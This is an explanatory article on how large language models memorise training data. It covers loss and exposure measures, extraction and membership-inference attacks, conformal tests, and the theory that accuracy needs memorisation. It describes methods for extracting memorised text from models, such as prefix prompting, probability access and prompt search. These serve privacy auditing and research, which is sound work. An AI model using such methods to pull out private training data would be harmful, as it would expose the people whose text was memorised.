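# Memorisation of training data in large pretrained models, and the extraction and membership attacks that reveal it

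## How language models are trained and what an attacker can see

A model has memorised a training example when it stores information about that example beyond what general knowledge of such data would supply. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar products, learn from trillions of words of web pages, scientific papers and computer code. Some of that text is private or under copyright, and most developers do not publish their training data, so researchers probe the finished models from outside. Extraction means getting a model to output a memorised training example, verbatim or nearly so. Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) adds benchmark contamination as a reason to test for membership, because test questions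 that leak into the training data inflate a model's scores.

Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024), in *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, found no universally accepted definition of memorisation, and the choice of definition changes the results. Some of the clearest evidence is also hard to generalise, because it comes from models that went over a small dataset several times late in training, whereas a large model learns most of what it knows from an enormous dataset that it goes through about once.

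### Tokens, probabilities and loss

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A separate program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the vocabulary of SmolLM3, a small open model, at about 128,000 tokens. Tokenizers differ, so token counts from different developers are only roughly comparable. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion training tokens, which would be more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers it compares.

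Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these numbers along the text. Take the sentence "Ruth moved to Oslo." with invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability, given the tokens before it | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| moved | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| to | 0.5 | 0.69 |
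| Oslo | 0.004 | 5.52 |
| . | 0.4 | 0.92 |

Multiplying the middle column gives 0.000000008, or eight in a billion. Numbers this small are awkward, and longer texts always have smaller ones, so researchers average the logarithms instead. The result is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(token i | all tokens before it)

where n is the number of tokens. Here the loss is 3.73. Suppose that the model then trains on this sentence and the probability of "Oslo" rises from 0.004 to 0.4. The loss falls to 2.81, and the whole fall comes from one token. General knowledge of English is enough to make "to" likely after "moved". It is not enough to make "Oslo" likely after "Ruth moved to", and a model that gives it a probability of 0.4 probably holds something about this Ruth.

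A low loss alone, however, is weak evidence that a text was in the training data. "Thank you very much." has a low loss under any competent model, whether or not that exact line was in the training data. For scale, *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reports an average loss that fell to roughly 1.7 by the end of a 7.1-trillion-token training run, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 0.18 for the correct token.

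The model computes these probabilities from its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters, and Kimi (2026) reports 2.8 trillion for its Kimi K3. At each training step, the training program takes a batch of text, computes the loss on it, works out which direction of change in each parameter would lower that loss, and moves the parameter a little in that direction. The learning rate sets the size of the move. This procedure does not separate general patterns from specific details, so the update that makes "to" more likely after "moved" also makes "Oslo" more likely after "Ruth moved to".

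### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training and uses a broad dataset. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller dataset, for example to make it follow instructions or adapt it to hospital records. An epoch is one full pass of training over a dataset.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published every stage of training for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit. These are the figures for the version with seven billion parameters, which comes in a reasoning variant and an instruction-following variant:

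| | Pretraining | Fine-tuning (reasoning) | Fine-tuning (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 5.93 trillion | 45.4 billion | 3.4 billion |
| Epochs | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 at its peak, 0.00003 at the end | 0.00005 | 0.00008 |
| Tokens per batch | 4.2 million | 1 million | 1 million |

Pretraining used about 130 times as many tokens as the larger fine-tuning run and over 1,700 times as many as the smaller one. Other developers use similar proportions. SmolLM3 was pretrained on 8 trillion tokens and then trained on 37.5 billion unique tokens. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* converts these amounts to 32 terabytes and 150 gigabytes. The largest pretraining runs use more data, with about 15.1 trillion tokens for the 375-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) and 33 trillion for the larger DeepSeek-V4 model.

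Several of these differences should make fine-tuning data easier to memorise. Each text is used more than once, and each makes up a larger share of its batch, so it has more influence on the direction of the step. Fine-tuning also comes last, so there is less later training to overwrite what the model learned from the data. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a survey by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), reports several studies in which models tended to forget examples from early in training unless those examples appeared again.

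The learning rate is less clear-cut. In Olmo 3 the fine-tuning rates are well below the peak pretraining rate but above the final one, so a fine-tuning text changes the parameters less than an early pretraining text and more than a late one, other things being equal. In *K2-Horizon*, almost all the pretraining runs end at their peak learning rate, and the developers average the last saved versions of the model instead of lowering the rate. The last documents in such a run are therefore learned at the full rate, whereas in Olmo 3 the rate has fallen to a tenth of its peak by that point.

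Many recent models also go through a middle stage, usually called mid-training, on a smaller selection of higher-quality text. The seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was mid-trained on 100 billion tokens, while the learning rate fell from about 0.0002 to zero. Mid-training resembles pretraining because it uses a broad mix of data, and fine-tuning because it comes near the end of training, so results from mid-training may not hold for either.

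The number of epochs also may not match the number of times a model sees a given text. Some pretraining runs cover much less than one epoch. The run in *Closing the Loop* (2026) drew about 210 billion tokens from a corpus of 2.28 trillion, or 9% of a single pass, and repeated none of them. But a model can see a text more than once even in a single epoch, because the dataset may contain copies. Olmo 3 trained for one epoch on a mixture in which the best web text could appear up to seven times.

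### What an attacker can see

"Attacker" is the usual word for anyone who runs an extraction or membership attack, including researchers who audit their own models. What the attacker can do depends on how the developer makes the model available.

An attacker who sees only text output, as in an ordinary chat product, can write a prompt, read the reply and compare it with known text. The attacker can estimate probabilities only by repeating a prompt many times. In the example above, a model given no opening text would produce "Ruth moved to Oslo." about once in 125 million attempts. If the attacker supplies "Ruth moved to", the model trained on the sentence continues with "Oslo" about 40 times in 100, and the other model does so less than once in 100. Many extraction tests therefore begin by giving the model the start of a passage. A refusal or an unrelated reply is weak evidence that the text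 is absent, because the developer may have trained the product to behave like an assistant or may filter its output.

Some developers also return token probabilities through a programming interface. If the interface returns them for text the attacker supplies, the attacker can compute the model's loss on that text without having the model generate it. Most membership tests rely on this access.

Third, the attacker may hold the model's parameters, usually called the weights. DeepSeek, for instance, offers its V4 models for download. With the weights, an attacker can compute any probability, run the model without a product's filters, and train it further. The Olmo 3 release includes the training data and intermediate versions of the model as well as the weights. This matters more to researchers than to attackers, because it lets researchers check whether a supposed member was really in the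 training data.

An attacker may also have a reference model, which is a second model trained with or without the example in question, and use it to judge how unusual the target's score is. If both models predict a sentence well, the sentence is probably just easy to predict. Banaei and colleagues distinguish four situations. The attacker may have no reference at all, or only a published earlier version of the target, from before its last stage of training. An attacker with more money could train a new model using the same recipe but with the data in a different order. The ideal reference is a model produced by repeating the target's training run with only the documents under test replaced. No real attacker has this, but researchers can sometimes build it.

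### How to score a membership attack

A membership attack gives each text a score, and the attacker calls every text above some threshold a member. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attacker correctly calls members. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly calls members. Suppose that an attack scores 100 members and 100 non-members from 1 to 4:

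| Score | Members with this score | Non-members with this score | True-positive rate if the threshold is here | False-positive rate if the threshold is here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 4% | 1% |
| 3 | 46 | 14 | 50% | 15% |
| 2 | 35 | 25 | 85% | 40% |
| 1 | 15 | 60 | 100% | 100% |

Lowering the threshold increases both the share of members the attack correctly identifies and the share of non-members it wrongly flags. The AUC is the area under the curve that plots the first share against the second, and it summarises the attack's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member, with ties counting half. Of the 10,000 possible pairs of a member and a non-member in the table, the member scores higher in 6,406 and ties in 2,423. The AUC is therefore 0.76, compared with 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect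 attack.

An attack with an AUC of 0.76 may find only 4% of members when its false-positive rate is held to 1%, meaning that it wrongly flags one non-member in a hundred. Banaei and colleagues found a similar result when they re-ran the mid-training stage of OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter predecessor of Olmo 3. They matched documents in pairs by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one of each pair for the training data. For documents included once, the best attack without a reference model had an AUC of 0.566. Comparing the model's loss with that of a reference raised the AUC to 0.603 with the earlier version, 0.745 with the retrained model and 0.767 with the ideal reference. Even with the ideal reference, the attack found only 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%.

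The proportion of members among the texts tested also matters. In the table, four members and one non-member are above the strictest threshold, so 80% of the flagged texts are members. If only 20 texts in 10,000 were members, the same threshold would catch about one of them and wrongly flag about 100 others. Banaei and colleagues calculated that at this proportion, 0.2%, under 1% of the documents their attack flagged would be members.

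### The claim in its parts

Satvaty and colleagues describe memorisation as a model's tendency to store and reproduce exact passages from its training data, and Xiong and colleagues treat it as a privacy risk of large models in general. Behind the broad claim that large models memorise their data stand five narrower ones:

1. Training goes over the data many times.
2. Large models therefore store individual examples.
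3. Extraction shows that they do.
4. Membership inference shows that they do.
5. What researchers find in fine-tuned models holds for pretrained ones.

These claims can be true or false independently. A model might store examples it has seen only once, in which case the storage is real and the inference is wrong. The coin-flip experiment suggests that this happens in mid-training. After a single insertion, the included document gained more in probability than its held-out partner in 85.4% of pairs, though the average advantage was only about 2% in the probability of each token.

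Extraction might succeed for a few passages that were copied many times and reveal nothing about the rest of the data. It might also appear to succeed when a passage is so predictable that a model could produce it without training on it.

Membership inference can understate or overstate how much a model reveals about its training data. The same experiment found a trace that was clear on average but nearly useless for identifying any one document. If all the members in a test are older than the non-members, an attack may score well by picking up differences in topic or style. Banaei and colleagues cite earlier work by Das and others in which simple classifiers with no access to the model beat published attacks on several such tests. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) examines whether poor results on pretrained models come from weak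 attacks or from a deeper limit. Using 128 reference models, it found that strong attacks can succeed on pretrained models.

In the figures so far, membership attacks succeed more often against fine-tuned models than against pretrained ones, as expected. An attack in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reached an average AUC of 0.826 across six datasets. On one of them it identified 19.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with the 3.8% for documents inserted once in mid-training. The two studies used different models, texts and attacks, so the gap cannot be attributed to fine-tuning alone. Xiong and colleagues consider it an open question whether the known laws relating memorisation to model size and length of training apply to models fine-tuned for a particular domain.

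## What it means for a model to have memorised an example

Researchers use four main measures of memorisation: the exposure of a planted secret, the effect of including an example in training, the model's ability to complete a passage, and the number of bits of information the model stores. Some texts count as memorised under one measure but not under another.

### Exposure of a planted secret

General knowledge is no help in predicting a random number. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, therefore wrote a sentence with a blank in it, filled the blank with a random value and added the sentence to the training data. They call such a sentence a canary. After training, they ranked every value that could have filled the blank by the probability the model gave it. The exposure of the canary is

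exposure = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(rank of the planted value)

In one experiment, a model of about 600,000 parameters was trained on five megabytes of financial news plus the sentence "The random number is 281265017". Of the billion possible nine-digit strings, the model ranked the planted one most likely, so its exposure was log₂(1,000,000,000) − log₂(1), or about 30. If it had ranked 1,000th, its exposure would have been about 20. Someone guessing blindly would need half a billion attempts on average to find the number, but someone following the model's ranking would need only one. For a number that the model never saw, the median exposure is 1.

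Some texts are easy for any model to predict, so low loss alone does not show that a model has memorised a text. Exposure avoids this problem because it compares the canary with alternatives that differ only in the random part.

A high exposure does not mean that the model will output the secret. In the same experiment, the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, although the planted number began with 2. Exposure also depends on the number of possible values. A secret ranked first among 1,000 values has an exposure of about 10, and one ranked first among a billion has an exposure of about 30. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a study of fine-tuning that uses the same formula, includes this warning.

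The amount of training data also affects memorisation. Carlini and colleagues planted canaries in the training data of Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, which was trained on billions of word sequences. Canaries that made up about one in a billion sequences had negligible exposure. Even a canary planted 10,000 times had an exposure of only 10, too low for the researchers to extract it. They attribute the low exposure to the size of the dataset, because the model was trained on each canary fewer times than a model trained for many epochs would be.

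Canaries are also unusual texts, and the choice of canary affects the result. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) planted several kinds while pretraining a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model memorised strings of rare tokens most strongly and strings of randomly chosen tokens least. Exposure is therefore good evidence that a model can store arbitrary details, but weaker evidence of how much ordinary text it stores.

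### The difference made by including the example

Counterfactual memorisation applies to any text. It compares models that trained on the example with models that did not:

counterfactual memorisation = average score with the example − average score without it

The score can be any measure of how well a model predicts the example, such as its probability. This definition comes closest to the everyday meaning of memorising, because it isolates what the model learned from that example. It also takes a lot of compute, because each side of the subtraction needs its own training runs. Banaei and colleagues used a similar method that needs less compute, comparing each included document with a similar one they had left out.

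The effect of removing a text from the training data depends on what else the data contains. If there are 1,000 other copies, removing one changes almost nothing, however well the model has memorised the text.

### Whether the model can complete the passage

In a test of discoverable extraction, researchers give the model the start of a training passage and check whether it produces the rest. They commonly use 50 tokens, or about 37 words, for both the prompt and the continuation. The model usually picks the most probable token at every step (greedy decoding), so each passage either passes or fails. A finer-grained version calculates the probability that the model would produce the whole continuation if it sampled each token according to its predicted probabilities.

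*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) describes discoverable extraction as the standard metric in research and in developers' reports on new models. It needs only the finished model and some of its training data. Exposure and counterfactual memorisation need control over training, and outsiders can afford to fine-tune a model far more easily than to pretrain one. As a result, the evidence on fine-tuned and pretrained models often comes from different measures.

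Some definitions of extraction are broader. Cooper and colleagues quote one from 2021 under which a string is extractable if it is the model's most probable continuation of at least one opening text. Another, from 2023, allows any prompt that an attacker can construct without access to the training data.

### Memorisation in bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, start from the link between prediction and compression. If a model gives a text the probability p, a compression program that uses the model can store the text in about −log₂ p bits. The better the prediction, the shorter the file. They then use a reference model to stand for general knowledge, and count how many more bits the trained model saves:

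unintended memorisation = H(text | reference) − H(text | reference and trained model)

Here H(text | reference) is the length in bits of the shortest description of the text for someone who already has the reference model. Nobody can compute the shortest description exactly, so Morris and colleagues estimate it from the two models' probabilities:

unintended memorisation ≈ log₂ max(p_model, p_reference) − log₂ p_reference

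Unintended memorisation is zero whenever the reference model predicts the text at least as well as the trained model. In the earlier example, training on "Ruth moved to Oslo." made "Oslo" 100 times as probable and changed nothing else. If the reference is the model before that training, the trained model holds log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, of unintended memorisation about the sentence. It could hold those bits without producing the whole sentence in a test.

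This measure needs no retraining, and researchers can add it up over a dataset, which is how Morris and colleagues estimate a model's total storage capacity. Choosing the reference is difficult. In their experiments on text, they used a larger model trained on a bigger dataset that included the smaller model's training examples. If the reference has also memorised a passage, the measure counts it as general knowledge. Morris and colleagues regard counterfactual memorisation as a special case of their measure, in which the reference is another model of the same family.

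### Where the measures disagree

Exposure does not apply to the texts below, because none of them is a random value from a known list. The other three measures give these results:

| Text | Counterfactual memorisation, removing one copy | Discoverable extraction | Unintended memorisation in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence that the prompt asks the model to repeat | None | Does not arise, because the prompt must be the text that came before the passage | None, if the reference can repeat it too |
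| The answer to a sum | None, if the model can do the sum anyway | Yes | None, if the reference can do the sum |
| A famous quotation | Almost none | Yes | Almost none, if the reference knows it too |
| A short common phrase | Almost none | Often yes | Almost none |
| A passage present only as a near-duplicate | None, because there is no exact copy to remove | Often yes | Some, unless the reference also knows it |

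"Repeat after me" prompts are a problem for the broader definitions of extraction, since a capable model can repeat nearly any text in its prompt. Cooper and colleagues asked the instruction-following version of OLMo 2 32B, a 32-billion-parameter model related to the OLMo models described earlier, to repeat passages from Wikipedia. It reproduced 70.1% of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 that were too recent to be in it, so the 70.1% is not evidence of memorisation. The 2021 paper had already addressed this problem by using only short prompts.

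Morris and colleagues give the example of training data that contains the question "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" followed by the correct 31-digit answer. A model that completes the answer may have stored the digits or may have worked them out. The digits add nothing to the count of memorised bits if the reference model can do the arithmetic, but they add about 100 bits if it cannot. The count therefore depends on what the researcher treats as general knowledge.

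The measures differ most on famous quotations. "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", a line from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, appears on a great many web pages. Removing one page from the training data would make almost no difference, and any reference model trained on the web would have learned the line too. But a model that reproduces the line must have stored it, because general knowledge of English or hockey is not enough to infer the exact wording. The right measure depends on the purpose. Someone worried about privacy may want to know whether including one particular document revealed anything, which is a counterfactual question. Publishers worried about copying are more likely to care whether the model can produce the text at all, whichever copy it learned from.

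Completing a short phrase is also weak evidence of memorisation, because there are few plausible ways to continue it. Near-duplicates raise the question of what it means for a text to be in the training data, and much of the dispute over extraction depends on the answer.

### The objection that output proves nothing

A model can produce text that was not in its training data, so producing a training passage does not prove that it stored the passage. Morris and colleagues make this argument in general terms, noting that a suitable prompt can make a model output almost any string. Two sets of experiments support the argument.

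In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues pretrained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They prompted the models with the first 25 tokens of every document and checked whether the output matched the next 25. The model with 1.6 billion parameters completed 151,598 of these sequences exactly. The researchers then deleted the completed sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch. In the worst case, the new model still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences.

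Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the experiment in their own pretraining run. Their model completed 74.4% of the test sequences without having trained on the exact wording.

To find the cause, Liu and colleagues searched the original data for text similar to a small random sample of the surviving sequences, and found near-duplicates of every one. They also tried stricter deletion, removing any stretch of training text that shared five consecutive tokens with a target sequence. The share of sequences that the new model could still complete fell to about 1%, and those were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case in which a model had composed an unpredictable passage independently.

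They also showed that searching the training data for exact matches can miss a text whose content is clearly present. They took passages of about 250 tokens that were too recent to be in the models' original training data, and created up to 2,000 damaged copies of each. In one version, they replaced about half the tokens with random ones, so long runs of the original almost never survived. After fine-tuning on the damaged copies, even a model with half a billion parameters could complete the original passage exactly.

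These results are a strong argument against using exact matches to decide what was in the training data, but a weaker one against extraction. The fall from 40% to 1% suggests that most of the surviving sequences came from near-duplicates, in which case the model had still learned the text from its training data. Liu and colleagues also report a high overlap between the sequences that models complete and those in the data.

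Morris and colleagues more directly challenge the use of extraction as evidence of memorisation. They trained small models on sets of 64-token sequences from the web, with all exact duplicates removed, and tested how often each model completed a sequence from its first 32 tokens. With very small training sets, the models completed every sequence. As the training sets grew, the rate fell and levelled off above zero, at almost exactly the rate for 10,000 sequences not used in training. Morris and colleagues conclude that on a large deduplicated dataset, all successful extraction comes from generalisation.

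This result is good evidence that a low but non-zero extraction rate can arise without memorisation. It does not show that the same holds for large pretrained models, whose training data contains a lot of duplicated text. The result is also an average, so a few memorised sequences could go unnoticed among many predictable ones. Failed extraction also does not mean that nothing was stored. In some of the same experiments, a membership attack scored 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing, while the extraction rate was zero.

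### Comparing members with matched non-members

Morris and colleagues reached their conclusion by comparing training text with unseen text, and Cooper and colleagues defend extraction with the same kind of comparison. A model cannot have memorised text it never saw, so its success on unseen text shows how well it can do from predictability alone. If it does clearly better on comparable training text, the excess is evidence of memorisation.

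They count near-duplicates as members, because training on a slightly different copy still exposes the model to the content. A text is a non-member only if nothing in the training data comes within a chosen distance of it, such as a few changed tokens. They therefore argue that both Liu and colleagues and Morris and colleagues treated some members as unseen text. This criticism fits Liu and colleagues' 40% figure well but the 1% figure less well, because the strictest deletion would have removed nearly all near-duplicates.

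The comparison also has to use the same model, the same method and similar text. Schwarzschild and others proposed in 2024 that a model has memorised a text if an automated search can find a shorter prompt that makes the model produce it. They tested random strings and recent news articles, and the search never found such a prompt for either. But those tests used different models from the main results, and neither kind of text resembles a famous quotation.

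Cooper and colleagues ran a closer check on Llama 2 13B, which Meta released in 2023, with a slightly relaxed criterion for success. The search found a 14-token prompt for the 17-token Gretzky line. Partly by reusing words from the target text, it also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026. The model may well have memorised the Gretzky line, but this method cannot show that, because it also succeeded on a remark made after the model was released.

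### The conformal test, step by step

Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison into a statistical procedure called a conformal test:

1. Fix the model, the prompts and the method of scoring, and choose an acceptable false-positive rate.
2. Collect N non-members, called controls, that match the texts under test in source, format and length.
3. Score the controls and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
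4. Multiply the false-positive rate by N + 1 and round down to a whole number, K. The Kth-highest control score is the threshold.
5. Score each text under test, and conclude that the model has memorised it only if its score is above the threshold.

Suppose that there are 19 controls and the chosen rate is 10%. Then 0.10 × 20 = 2, so the threshold is the second-highest control score. The score is the probability that the model produces the right continuation. If the three highest control scores are 0.03, 0.004 and 0.001, three texts under test might come out like this:

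| Text | Score | Controls that score at least as high | p-value | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 1/20 = 5% | Memorised |
| B | 0.01 | 1 | 2/20 = 10% | Memorised |
| C | 0.004 | 2 | 3/20 = 15% | None |

The p-value is (1 + the number of controls that score at least as high as the text) ÷ (N + 1), where the added 1 counts the text itself. Text C does not pass because it only ties with the threshold.

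If text B were a non-member chosen in the same way as the controls, its score would be equally likely to land in any of the 20 places. Its chance of meeting the threshold by landing in the top two would therefore be 2 in 20, or 10%. This requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed.

The lowest false-positive rate that the test can support depends on the number of controls. With 19 controls it is 1 in 20, and a rate of 0.1% needs at least 999. The guarantee is an average over possible sets of controls. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, Cooper and colleagues calculate that the true rate would be between about 0.03% and 0.2% for 95% of the sets that a researcher might draw. The guarantee also applies to each text separately, so a researcher who tested 5,000 non-members at 0.1% should expect about five false positives.

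The test handles "repeat after me" prompts without a special rule. Such a prompt raises the controls' scores as much as the members', so the threshold rises too and the members no longer stand out.

### The Wikipedia experiment

Cooper and colleagues applied the method to OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They compared 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data ends, with 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. They gave the model 50 tokens from each passage and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 10, or the next 50, exactly.

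| Length of continuation | Members that the model completed | False-positive floor from the controls | Floor as a share of the member rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

At 10 tokens, predictability alone can account for about a quarter of what looks like extraction. A researcher who tested only members would have attributed the whole 7.54% to memorisation. The problem is worse for shorter continuations. When the continuation was a single token, the model predicted it correctly for 65% of members and 58% of non-members.

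At 50 tokens, the model completed 37 members and one control, and that control turned out to contain older text that was in the training data. (The floor is 0.04% rather than 0.02% because the test again adds 1 to the count.) Long exact matches are therefore much rarer than short ones, but each is much better evidence.

Subtracting the floor from the member rate leaves 5.7 percentage points at 10 tokens and 0.7 at 50. These figures have very different false-positive rates, so they don't show that short continuations reveal more memorisation. For a fairer comparison, Cooper and colleagues scored each continuation by its probability and set the false-positive rate to about 0.1% for both lengths. At 10 tokens, a continuation then needed a probability above 0.95 to count as memorised. At 50 tokens, about nine in a million was enough, because the model almost never assigns even that small a probability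 to unseen text of that length. After subtracting the false-positive rate, they found memorisation in 1.06% of members at 10 tokens and 2.64% at 50.

The 2.64% is well above the 0.74% that the model completed by greedy decoding, so the test detects memorised passages that a simple completion test misses. Some of these passages would take very many attempts to obtain, and Cooper and colleagues call text "extractable" only if a model would produce it within a realistic number of tries.

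The reliability of the result depends on how well the controls match the members. Some controls may themselves be members, because a new Wikipedia entry can reuse old text. Cooper and colleagues found 12 such passages among their 5,000. Most had very high scores, which raised the threshold and hid real memorisation. At the strictest false-positive rate, about 0.02%, removing the 12 passages raised the estimated share of memorised members from 0.44% to 3.06%.

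The opposite error, mistaking some predictable passages for memorised ones, is more worrying. The controls are all newer than the members, and entries about recent people and events may be harder to predict for that reason alone, which would make the threshold too low. This could explain part of the gap at 10 tokens, but it is less likely to explain 37 completions against one at 50 tokens. Some texts have no good match. Cooper and colleagues give the example of the Sherlock Holmes stories, because Arthur Conan Doyle is dead and cannot write new ones to serve as controls. A researcher could compare them with other detective fiction, but the conclusion would be weaker.

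### What a failed test means

If a text does not score above the threshold, the test has found no evidence of memorisation, but the model may still have memorised the text. A different prompt or scoring method might reveal this, or the information the model holds may be too faint to distinguish the text from the controls. The test limits how often researchers wrongly conclude that a model has memorised something, but not how often they miss real memorisation.

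In the Wikipedia experiment, about 97% of the training passages fell below the threshold for 50-token continuations. The 2.64% figure is therefore a minimum for the share of passages that the model memorised, if the controls are a fair match.

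## Why models store individual examples: rare cases and storage capacity

Research on rare examples suggests that a model has to memorise some of its training data to be accurate, although machine-learning courses usually present memorisation as the opposite of learning general patterns. A model's storage capacity limits how much it can memorise, and measurements put that limit far below the size of the training data for today's pretrained models.

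### The rare-case argument

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, set out to explain why the most accurate image classifiers fit nearly all their training images, including mislabelled ones and oddities that seem useless for prediction. The argument has six steps:

1. The data is a mixture of many kinds of example. Photographs of birds, for instance, differ by species, angle and background.
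2. A few kinds are common and a great many are rare. The learning algorithm has no advance information about how common each kind is.
3. The algorithm cannot reliably label a kind until it has seen at least one example of it.
4. In a dataset of n examples, many kinds appear exactly once. Some of these make up about 1/n of all data and will probably turn up again. Others are so rare that they almost never will.
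5. Memorising the label of a single example improves accuracy if its kind is moderately rare, and makes almost no difference if its kind is extremely rare.
6. One example is not enough to tell which it is. An algorithm that skips the useless examples will therefore also skip useful ones and lose accuracy.

The following case adapts one of Feldman's. The dataset has 1,000 examples. Each kind of example has one of two equally likely labels, and knowing the label of one kind doesn't help predict the label of another.

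| | Moderately rare kinds | Extremely rare kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 500 | 500,000 |
| Frequency of each kind | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Kinds expected to appear exactly once | 184 | 500 |
| Share of future examples that belong to those kinds | 18.4% | 0.05% |
| Error added by guessing their labels | 9.2 percentage points | 0.025 percentage points |

Only 184 (27%) of the 684 kinds that appear once are worth memorising, and nothing in the data shows which they are, so the algorithm has to memorise all 684 labels to get the full benefit. Given the true frequencies, it could ignore the other 500 kinds, which are extremely rare, with almost no loss of accuracy.

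Feldman's theorem gives the cost in general:

extra error ≥ τ × expected number of single examples that the model labels wrongly

where τ is the expected frequency of a kind, given that it appeared once. In the example, τ is 0.00027 and a model that guesses gets 342 single examples wrong, which gives the same 9.2 points.

Feldman also calculated the added error for a more realistic distribution, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 kinds, 50,000 examples and 10 labels, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. The best achievable error is about 15%, and a model that does not fit these examples has an error about 7 points higher.

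The result depends on there being enough moderately rare kinds. Without them, ignoring the single examples costs almost nothing, however many there are.

### The test on images

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on three collections of labelled images. They measured counterfactual memorisation, using the probability of a correct label as the score. They trained thousands of models, each on a random 70% of the images, and compared the models that had trained on a given image with those that had not. This avoided retraining without each image in turn, which would have taken millions of runs.

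About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered accuracy on new images by 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6 points. This difference is modest, and better evidence comes from 1,641 pairs in which one memorised training image clearly improved accuracy on one test image. The pairs included 1,462 test images (2.9% of the test set), of which 1,298 depended on a single training image, as the theory predicts.

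On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, Feldman and Zhang removed the memorised training images that had matching test images. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the matching test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. Memorising the removed images had therefore helped the model almost only with a few similar test images.

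Some of the pairs were near-duplicates or photographs taken together, so part of the benefit is an accident of how the collections were made. These pairs almost always had the strongest effects. Over 80% of the pairs had weaker effects, and most of those were similar-looking images from different sets of photographs.

### From labels to whole examples

A label holds only a few bits, far less than a document. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) proved the stronger result that, for some tasks, any model close to the best achievable accuracy must store nearly all the information in many of its training examples, including details irrelevant to the task.

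One of these tasks is a simplified form of next-token prediction. Each kind of text has a hidden reference string of random 0s and 1s. A training example is the beginning of that string, cut off at a random point, with some digits randomly flipped. At test time the model receives another beginning of the same string, cut off somewhere else, and must predict the next digit.

Suppose the reference string is 0110100 and its only training example is 01111, which gives the first five digits with an error in the fourth. The model has to store all five digits because the test could cover any of them. That includes the wrong digit, because the model has no second example that would reveal the error. Similarly, a web page about a little-known person might mix facts with typing errors, and a model trained on no other page about that person would have little basis for telling them apart.

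Brown and colleagues also calculated how the requirement changes with accuracy. In the version without flipped digits, a model whose error rate is ε above the best achievable must store at least this many bits about a single example:

(d + 1)/2 × (1 − h(2ε))

Here d is the length of the reference string, (d + 1)/2 is the average length of an example, and h is the binary entropy function, which rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1/2. If examples average 500 digits, a model with the best achievable accuracy must store all 500 bits. A model whose accuracy is one percentage point lower must store at least 429 bits, and a model whose accuracy is five points lower must store at least 266 bits.

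These figures apply to kinds with only one example. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) extended the analysis to several examples of the same kind. In one simple task, the total amount that an accurate model must memorise is roughly inversely proportional to the number of examples. In another, introduced by Brown and colleagues, it falls by a factor of about four with each additional example. The extra examples must be independent, so exact copies would not have this effect.

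### Whether web text fits the theory

Language models trained on web text meet some of the assumptions behind these theorems, and Feldman and colleagues argue that the theory therefore applies to them. Predicting the next token is a classification task in which the labels are the entries in the vocabulary. Passages with similar meanings form clusters, many of which have only a few examples in the training data. Neural networks also tend to treat similar inputs alike, so learning one example affects predictions on others.

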